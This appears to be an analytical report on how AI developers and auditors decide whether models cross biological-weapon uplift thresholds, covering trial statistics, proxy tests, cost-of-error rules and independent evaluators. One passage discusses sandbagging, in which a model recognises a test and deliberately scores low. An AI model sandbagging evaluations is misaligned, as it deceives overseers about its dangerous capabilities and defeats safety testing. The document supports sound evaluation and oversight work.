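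Pooling narrows the interval but doesn't rule out a doubling. If the estimates for the core sequence are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% probability that the models at least doubled completion. Whether that is low enough to proceed depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Readers also need to know which estimate an interval belongs to. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports the 5% and 7% completion rates and then gives a best estimate for the average novice of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the pooled model, but a reader would naturally take it for the interval comparing the two completion rates, which is 0.24 to 2.62.

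Counting only regular attenders lowered the p-value for cell culture from 0.059 to 0.025, but the risk ratio rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. The difference between the groups grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points because almost everyone excluded had failed, so removing them raised both groups' success rates.

The restricted analysis arguably represents the threat better, since a determined attacker would keep trying. However, random assignment balanced the groups only at the start of the trial. If struggling participants gave up more readily in one group, the people left would no longer be comparable. Axelsson notes that analyzing only the people who followed the protocol leaves a study open to this kind of confounding. The exclusions look harmless here, because they removed similar numbers from each group, including two people in each who had succeeded at cell culture. For the core sequence,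 restricting the analysis didn't help, because it left the same nine successes. The risk ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.64.

**Correcting for many comparisons.** The planned analysis had four secondary outcomes, one for each task that followed measuring liquids. If the models had no effect and the four results were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125 for each outcome, and the cell culture result would then not be significant even among regular attenders.

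Active Site made no correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. This is defensible when missing a real effect is more dangerous than reporting a false one. Without a correction, though, a single p-value of 0.025 from one task and a restricted group is only suggestive.

OpenAI made the opposite choice in its 2024 trial of GPT-4, and a gain in total accuracy was no longer significant after its statistical correction. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this correction was critics' main objection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it needless and inappropriate, and argued that a larger sample would probably have settled the matter, since each group had only 25 people. Marcus also objected that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. No trial can prove that a model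 has exactly no effect, but a large enough trial can show that the effect is below a given margin.

The correction for testing several tasks matters less if the developer has the burden of proof. If the developer must rule out an effect as large as the margin on every task, it doesn't need the correction, because each added task gives it another chance to fail. With a margin of 2, the Active Site data would rule out such an effect on measuring liquids, cell culture and cloning, but not on virus production, measuring genetic material or the core sequence.

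## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed when the evidence is unclear

A developer about to release a model seldom has trial results for it, even inconclusive ones. Outside testers had 22 days with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, from October 26 to November 17, 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The laboratory sessions of the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks. So the developer has to decide on indirect evidence and know in advance whether doubt counts for or against stronger safeguards.

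### Why a low score is worth more than a high one

Most of the indirect evidence comes from proxy tests, which are cheaper substitutes for a study with people. The model usually works alone in these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model specialized for biology, lists tests of knowledge about biological risks, laboratory protocol questions, troubleshooting problems and tasks in which the model predicts experimental results. For its general models, OpenAI has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical tiers, as the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows.

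A novice whose experiment has failed needs a model that can work out why. If a model can't do this when an expert has written out the problem clearly, it is unlikely to do better with a novice's blurry photo and incomplete notes. A low score on expert-written problems is therefore good evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that it is above the threshold, because the novice still has to ask the right question, notice wrong answers and do the physical work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts on virology troubleshooting, yet models from about the same period produced no clear gain in Active Site's core sequence.

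Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose also that 95% of models above the threshold would pass a certain proxy test, and so would 60% of models below it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold becomes

after a fail: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

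after a pass: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

A fail makes the developer almost certain, while a pass barely changes its estimate. Once every new model passes, a pass provides no evidence, so the estimated chance stays at 20%.

A low score is reassuring only if the test covers something an attacker needs and the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. This is sensible, but the bound holds only for the prompts and tools used in the test, and users may later find better ones. Refusals also lower scores, so SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its results. This works well unless the model refuses mostly questions it would have got wrong, which makes the remaining score too high.

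A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging on the biology tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. If developers can't rule out sandbagging in a future model, low scores will lose much of their value as evidence too.

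### When a model passes everything

With its biological classifiers switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio found a similar score on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. It also found a modest improvement on questions about human pathogens, but lower scores than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capabilities.

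A model that scores almost three times as high as experts is well past the point where this test can provide more evidence about a threshold for helping novices. The gain of three percentage points over GPT-6 Astra doesn't matter for that purpose, and neither do the small declines elsewhere. The scores are still useful for checking whether a new model is far ahead of the last one. But because each model is compared only with the one before it, small gains could add up over several models without any single result looking alarming.

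Developers can respond by writing harder tests. OpenAI reported a perfect score on one cybersecurity test, worried that the material had been in the model's training data, and built a new test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory biology test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model can't have memorized those results, but with so few of them, a few lucky predictions could noticeably change the score. Another exploratory test grades new computational methods for accuracy and novelty, and OpenAI calls it "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity. That creativity is only a possible route to dangerous research, so a developer has to make two uncertain inferences, one from the score to creativity and another from creativity to the hazard.

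Sometimes a developer declares a result inconclusive. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not count this as crossing the threshold, because the test appeared saturated (models score too high for it to distinguish between them) and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but they would apply equally to many biology tests, and Anthropic has treated passing those as grounds for safeguards. A developer needs a rule for inconclusive results before testing, because such results don't determine what to do.

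### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, without having established that the model needed them. It did so because it could not rule out uplift at that level, according to its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Its evidence came from a small acquisition trial, the opinions of expert testers, and a range of proxy tests that included virology questions and LAB-Bench.

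Two months later, on July 17, OpenAI made its first High classification in biology. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High in the biological and chemical domain. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. It then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

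Both companies required evidence that a model was below the threshold, as in a non-inferiority test, so weak evidence led to more protection. Under a rule like Amazon's, the same evidence could have left both models in the lower tier.

### Where the latest models stand

| Model | Date | Threshold for helping novices | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | treated as reached | not reached |
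| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | treated as reached | not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | reached | not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | public version has strong biology safeguards | not reached |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | reached | not reached |

For Anthropic's models, the two columns refer to CB-1 and CB-2, the company's thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. For OpenAI's models, they refer to the High and Critical thresholds. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is the public version, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

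The companies' language about the lower threshold has become firmer since 2025. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold, whereas in August it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High. No published laboratory trial explains the change. The firmer judgment is plausible, because proxy scores have risen and the developers may have unpublished evidence, but the wording alone doesn't show that anyone measured the uplift.

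For the upper threshold, the developers have instead resolved their doubts by judging that it has not been crossed. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April 2026, after the planning trial that produced no fully viable plan. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, while acknowledging some uncertainty. It kept the biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5, which limits the damage if that judgment is wrong. But "some uncertainty" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance that the model can replace a world-leading specialist, and those chances would justify very different precautions.

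The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from teams of specialists who worked on difficult scientific problems with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card:

- No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
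- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about seven and a half times as fast. That is a large effect, but nobody observed the work being done without the model, so the graders had to imagine it. The low feasibility scores are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because the CB-2 threshold requires a design that works. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but rightly objects that Anthropic doesn't state what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without such a number, a feasibility score of 5 next year could lead to either verdict, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed its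 standard.

In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR also raises the concern that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The reviewers found that Anthropic last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, and they call for new ones from third parties. Automated tests would be quicker and easier for others to repeat, but models may soon saturate them too. The threat in Anthropic's threshold is a team that uses the model, and tests with specialists come closer to that, so it makes sense that they count for more.

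GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that it should be rated Critical for biology but isn't confident, and would worry more if OpenAI had not already rated it Critical for cybersecurity. That rating helps only partly, because protecting the weights from theft covers everything the model can do, but a filter for cyberattacks won't stop a dangerous question about biology.

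### The cost of each mistake

A developer in doubt can make two mistakes. It can treat a dangerous model as safe, which is a missed hazard, or restrict a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the model provides material uplift, and suppose a missed hazard costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, then

expected cost of keeping safeguards = 1 − *p*

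expected cost of removing them = *k* × *p*

Keeping the safeguards is cheaper when *kp* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, 1.42 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, gives a value for *p*. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval is centered at about 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in the natural logarithm. A doubling is then 1.12 standard deviations above the center, so the chance of at least a doubling is about 13%. For the core sequence, the chance is about 7%.

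| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*k*) | Cut-off | Typical task (13%) | Core sequence (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | remove | remove |
| 5 | 17% | remove | remove |
| 10 | 9% | keep | remove |
| 20 | 5% | keep | keep |
| 100 | 1% | keep | keep |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm (*k* = 10), the developer should keep the safeguards based on the typical task but remove them based on the core sequence, even though both estimates come from the same data and statistical model. The core sequence is closer to the threat, but its estimate depends heavily on data from the other tasks. Once *k* exceeds about 13, the developer should keep the safeguards on either basis, and for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the true ratio is probably well above that.

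The size of the increase that counts as material matters even more. If a 50% increase counts, the chance of a material increase on a typical task is about 41%, and the developer should keep the safeguards even if a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. If only a tripling counts, the chance is about 0.9%, and a miss would have to be more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm to justify keeping them.

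These probabilities also describe models from mid-2025. Suppose a current model's multiplier on success were 20% higher, which would move the central estimate from 1.39 to 1.67. The chance of at least a doubling would then rise from 13% to about 29%, and that doesn't include the extra uncertainty of extrapolating to a new model. A developer that uses the old trial for a new model should therefore treat 13% as a low estimate.

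A developer can change the ratio *k* by changing how much harm a false alarm does. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which let it offer the model to people in other fields but shut out biologists with harmless questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August 2026, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the harm from false alarms also fell by 85% and the protection stayed as good, a *k* of 10 would become about 67, and the cut-off would drop from 9% to 1.5%. More precise safeguards are therefore easier to justify on weak evidence, and a developer can loosen its filters without changing its view of what the model can do.

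Safeguards that don't work well raise the cut-off. The loss from missing a hazard is only the harm the safeguards would have prevented, so if they stop half of the harm, *k* falls from 10 to 5 and the cut-off rises to 17%. On the typical-task estimate, the developer should then repair the safeguards or, failing that, remove them.

The rule's obvious weakness is that somebody has to choose *k*. A developer loses customers when it raises a false alarm, but the public suffers most of the harm from a missed hazard, so a developer that considered only its own finances would choose too low a ratio. It should at least publish the ratio and the margin before testing, so that others can substitute their own. The rule also treats uplift just below the margin as harmless and uplift just above it as fully dangerous, although the harm presumably rises gradually.

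### Whether precaution can ever end

Critics can object that a developer who says it "cannot rule out" a capability never has to make a factual claim that might turn out to be wrong. No test excludes every possibility, and once a model passes all the proxy tests, no easy test remains that could show it lacks the capability. Biologists then face restrictions that no amount of evidence would lift. The label also stops being informative if every new model receives it.

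The record gives this objection some support. Developers' doubts have later become positive findings. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and OpenAI (2026) later described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level. In biology, no developer appears to have withdrawn a precautionary classification after further tests. But developers don't say "cannot rule out" about every model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 with the weaker safeguards, because it could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

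A stated cut-off answers most of the objection, because "cannot rule out" then means that the chance of material uplift is above a published number, and evidence can bring the chance below that number. With a margin of 2 and a *k* of 10, an estimated risk ratio of 1 with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 2.77 would be enough to rule out material uplift if the developer had no strong opinion beforehand, because it leaves a 9% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. If 6.6% of each group succeeded, as in Active Site's internet-only group, a trial with about 105 people per group would produce that interval. At *k* = 100, ruling out material uplift would take about 320 people per group.

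The same arithmetic shows how cautious the usual statistical conventions are. If the developer starts without a strong opinion, ruling out a margin at the one-sided 5% level corresponds roughly to a *k* of 19, which means treating a missed hazard as 19 times worse than a false alarm. The stricter 2.5% level corresponds roughly to a *k* of 39. Someone who considers a missed biological hazard a thousand times worse than a false alarm should find both levels too lenient.

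Timing is harder to fix than sample size. A trial that found today's model to be below the threshold would probably finish after the model had been replaced, and the developer would need a new argument for the successor. The result could still lower the estimated chance that a successor with similar proxy scores crosses the threshold, and it would apply directly to an open-weight model that stays in use for years. But for its newest model, a developer will usually have to rely on precaution until trials become faster or it finds a proxy test whose scores reliably track what novices achieve in the laboratory.

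## Auditing a developer's finding

A developer that finds its own model below a threshold avoids having to add stronger safeguards, so outsiders have good reason to check the finding. A reviewer can check part of it from the published report, but needs the study's protocol and data for the rest. The reviewer should start with the threshold's wording and turn to the statistics later, because a correct interval is of little use if the study measured something other than what the threshold describes.

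In a hypothetical report, a developer's threshold is a model that "meaningfully helps" people with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools of 2021. The developer randomly assigns 80 people to two groups of 40 and gives them three weeks to complete a harmless laboratory procedure. Twelve succeed with the model and eight with the internet alone (p ≈ 0.3). The developer concludes that there is "no meaningful uplift" and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

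### Matching the study to the threshold

The reviewer compares the participants, baseline and task in the study's description with those in the threshold's wording. In the invented report, neither the participants nor the baseline matches the threshold. The participants were master's students in molecular biology, and the internet-only group used an ordinary search engine with AI summaries switched on.

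A mismatch doesn't always undermine the finding, so the reviewer should work out whether each flaw makes uplift look smaller or larger. If a developer claims to be below a threshold, flaws that exaggerate uplift don't weaken the claim, because the true figure would be even lower. The AI summaries make uplift look smaller, so they weaken such a claim. Recruiting master's students could distort the result in either direction.

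The task is a better match for the threshold, which concerns making a weapon, because the participants did physical work. But the task covers only one procedure.

Some developers describe the threat too vaguely for anyone to make this comparison. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has about the right amount of detail. It describes a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in a technical subject and about $15,000 to spend.

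### What the developer fixed in advance

The reviewer then compares the dated protocol with the final report. The protocol should name the main outcome, define success, state the margin and the statistical test, and specify what the developer will do if the result is inconclusive. The developer fails this step if it set no margin, or if the protocol listed the report's main outcome as just one of many outcomes.

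Protocol changes are not always suspicious. Active Site changed one of its criteria after the trial, but before the researchers knew who was in which group. For each change, the reviewer should find out what the people who made it knew at the time.

The protocol in this invented example specifies completing the procedure as the main outcome, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. It doesn't set a margin, so the developer decided how large a difference counted as "meaningful" after seeing the result.

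A protocol that only the developer holds is weak evidence, because the developer could have edited it. To get full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer must state whether it preregistered the results that would have changed its conclusion, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, the developer sends five conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing, and meeting any three would move the model to a higher tier. One condition is novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. That number is only an illustration, but a reviewer could quickly check a result against a real threshold of this kind.

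### The model that participants used

Developers often keep training a model while a study is under way, so the reviewer asks exactly which version participants used and how it differs from the released one. In the invented study, participants used a snapshot from six weeks before release. The snapshot answered 38% of a set of troubleshooting questions correctly, and the released model answers 46%, so the study probably understates what the released model can do. A developer should at least report such a difference, as the developer in this example did.

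The reviewer also checks which safeguards were active and how often the model refused. The invented developer passes this check because it trained out the refusals and switched off its filters. But removing refusals can damage a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. The reviewer should therefore ask for scores from both versions and be suspicious if the unrestricted one does worse.

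In a test without human participants, strong elicitation means good prompts, suitable tools, and enough time and computing power. In a human study, it also depends on whether participants used the model well. Participants in the invented study had a half-hour introduction, and 6 of the 40 sent fewer than ten messages in three weeks, according to the logs. This is another reason to think the study understates uplift.

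### Rule-breaking and dropouts

The reviewer needs to know how many people the developer assigned to each group, how many finished and why the others left. Published totals sometimes include only the people who finished, which can hide a large difference between the groups. The reviewer also asks how the developer kept chatbots away from the internet-only group and whether anyone checked. If a report on a study lasting several weeks doesn't mention rule-breaking, the developer may not have looked for it.

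In an exit survey, 3 of the 40 people in the invented internet-only group admitted using a chatbot for the task, and 2 of the 3 had succeeded. Four people in the model group left during the first week, while nobody left the internet-only group. The developer counted all four as failures. This is reasonable if they gave up, since an attacker who gives up does no harm. But if they left because of illness or a new job, some might have succeeded had they stayed.

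The reviewer can't find out what would have happened, but can calculate how much it matters. The calculation should include the case least favorable to the developer's conclusion, even if that case is unlikely.

### Recomputing the interval

With these success rates, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

√(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/40) ≈ 0.40.

The two 1/40 terms adjust for group size and matter here because success was fairly common. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 / e^(1.96 × 0.40) to 1.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.40), or from about 0.7 to 3.3. The table adds the reviewer's checks.

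| Treatment of the data | With the model | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.50 | 0.69 to 3.27 |
| Leaving out the three chatbot users | 12 of 40 | 6 of 37 | 1.85 | 0.77 to 4.43 |
| Counting the four who left as successes | 16 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2.00 | 0.97 to 4.14 |
| Both changes | 16 of 40 | 6 of 37 | 2.47 | 1.08 to 5.63 |

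In the last row, the whole interval is above 1, so the same study would show uplift. That row is a limit, not an estimate, because it is very unlikely that all four dropouts would have succeeded when only a third of the others did. Leaving out the chatbot users also makes the two groups less comparable. But the published finding is fragile, because a handful of people can change it from "no significant difference" to "significant uplift".

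If a developer publishes only the ratio and the p-value, the reviewer can still recover an approximate confidence interval. For a ratio of 1.5, a two-sided p-value of 0.3 means the result is about 1.04 standard errors from no effect, so the standard error of the log ratio is ln(1.5) / 1.04, or about 0.39. This gives nearly the same interval. If the developer says only that the result was "not significant", the reviewer can't recompute anything, and the report fails at this step.

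### Comparing the interval with the margin

The published interval includes everything from the model cutting novices' success rate by almost a third to multiplying it by 3.3. "No meaningful uplift" would follow only if the developer had said beforehand that a tripling was too small to matter. The data support only the much weaker statement that the study did not detect uplift, reported with that range.

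Because the developer set no margin, the reviewer should report the result for several margins. The study rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. A margin of 3 is borderline because the upper limit falls below it, to 2.9, if the reviewer uses a one-sided 5% level. A developer that chose the level after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the study rules out a threefold increase.

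The conclusion also depends on the scale. The success rate was 10 percentage points higher with the model, with an interval from 9 points lower to 29 points higher. The study would narrowly rule out the 30-point uplift in the sample text, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The reviewer should use whichever scale the developer named in advance or, if it named neither, report both.

The hypothetical study was also too small for its purpose. If the model made no difference and 20% of each group succeeded, the developer would have needed about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance that the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates would fall entirely below 2.

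### Reading the decision against the evidence

A reviewer who has rejected the finding still has to judge the decision separately. Given the published figures and no strong prior opinion, there is about a 24% chance that the model at least doubled novices' success. Under the rule in the previous section, the developer should keep the stronger safeguards if a missed hazard is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed biological weapons hazard surely is, so the reviewer should also reject the decision to release the model with ordinary safeguards. If the developer had applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, the same data would have been enough to support that decision, though the phrase "no meaningful uplift" would still have been wrong.

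The reviewer should also look for reasons for the decision that aren't in the study. A developer may have relied on a rival's similar model, on unpublished tests or on the strength of its filters. Any of these could be legitimate, but no one can check them unless the developer states them. The decision fails this step if it depends on an argument that isn't in the report, or if the policy required a different response to an inconclusive result.

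### What published reports leave out

An outside reviewer can audit a developer's finding only if the developer publishes enough detail about the test. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025 to set out what developers should report, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to the threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and interpretation. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

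Some criteria concern how the developer reached its conclusion. The developer should state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. In the sample text, three of eight team members dispute the risk rating, and the developer explains what each of them thought and how it responded. Few companies would want to publish this, but it would help a reviewer find the weak points quickly.

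Developers can withhold dangerous details from the public without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, though readers then have to trust the body's competence as well as its independence.

The STREAM standard grades how well a developer reports a test, not the test itself, so a clear description of a bad study could get full marks. It covers question sets and similar tests, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix. That guidance recommends explaining how the researchers defined a novice, recruited participants and chose the task, and otherwise refers them to standards from other fields, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. A reviewer of an uplift study therefore can't rely on a high STREAM score.

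In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The table shows the best result for any single test in each report.

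| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Every report fell short of the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission matters most for an audit because, as with the invented report, any result below some unstated level could count as reassuring.

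These companies were among the most open at the time, so the average report was probably worse. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the low scores don't show that developers ignored it.

Small omissions can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer, which suggested no progress. On SecureBio's run of the harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but Reed and colleagues point out that few readers would have noticed its significance. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without expert scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others.

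### Reviewers with access to Anthropic

A reviewer with inside access doesn't depend on what the company chooses to publish. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports and has outsiders review parts of them. MCNAIR reviewed the finding on biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR has reviewed the sections on automated AI research. Its first review covered the February 2026 report, and METR (2026) later published an updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

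An audit should separate the finding from the decision, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) does for the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like" access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

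Redactions can remove most of what a second reviewer would need. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

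In biology, developers would more often withhold details for security reasons than for competitive ones. But a developer can publish the number of successes in each group, the dropouts and the margin without helping an attacker, so a reviewer should not accept security as a reason for redacting them.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid harsh verdicts, even if nobody asks it to.

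### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations whose staff will assess the company from the inside. They will look at its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. None of this is an audit of a biological uplift study, although the work on safeguards could affect the decision that follows such a study.

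The terms are narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people over four months and a similar right to explain the work's limits publicly.

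In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. The restriction would matter in an audit of an uplift study, because the staff who ran the study are most likely to know about a dropped outcome or an unreported problem with the internet-only group.

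### Legal powers and duties

A developer can withdraw voluntary access, but the EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on consent. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the documents it has requested are insufficient to check compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers. The Commission could therefore demand the protocol and data that an outside reviewer can only request.

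Illinois has gone furthest in making audits routine. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will need an independent audit from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the audits are annual and cover compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks.

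A compliance audit is narrower than an audit of a finding. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and protected the model as its framework requires. But if the framework has no margin, the invented developer might well pass, because it has no rule for how much uplift is meaningful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly objects that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. The problem is easier to fix for uplift, because a developer can state a success rate, an interval and a margin. Until developers write such numbers into their frameworks, a legally required audit could confirm that a company followed its procedure without testing whether its conclusion was right.

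## When evidence justifies revising a threshold

An auditor checks a finding against a threshold, but the developer can revise that threshold before releasing its next model. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Such revisions can involve four kinds of change, which need different evidence: reclassifying a model, changing the test, moving the threshold, and changing the safeguards it triggers. Critics tend to call all of them "moving the goalposts".

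### Four changes and the evidence for each

**Reclassifying a model** moves it to a different tier without changing the tiers themselves. This requires evidence about that model, such as results from a new trial or from a better way of prompting it. Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic would reassess a model while upgrading it to ASL-3 safeguards, to confirm that it didn't need stronger ones.

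**Changing the test** requires evidence that the old one no longer shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, perhaps because every model passes or the questions have leaked. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic added two measures to a test of biological sequence design because they distinguished better between recent models. Opus 4.8 had beaten every other Claude model on one of the original measures, but it did poorly on the new version of that measure. A developer that switched versions without saying so could have made the model look much less capable. Anthropic reported both versions and kept its pass marks on the original measures, for which it had scores from human participants.

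Moving the threshold changes how much help counts as dangerous, who would be receiving it, or what kind of harm it would be for. Justifying that change requires evidence about the danger itself: how many people attempt attacks, what stops them, how much damage they could do, and how good the defenses are. If models keep coming close to a threshold, they are improving, but that doesn't show that the threshold is too low.

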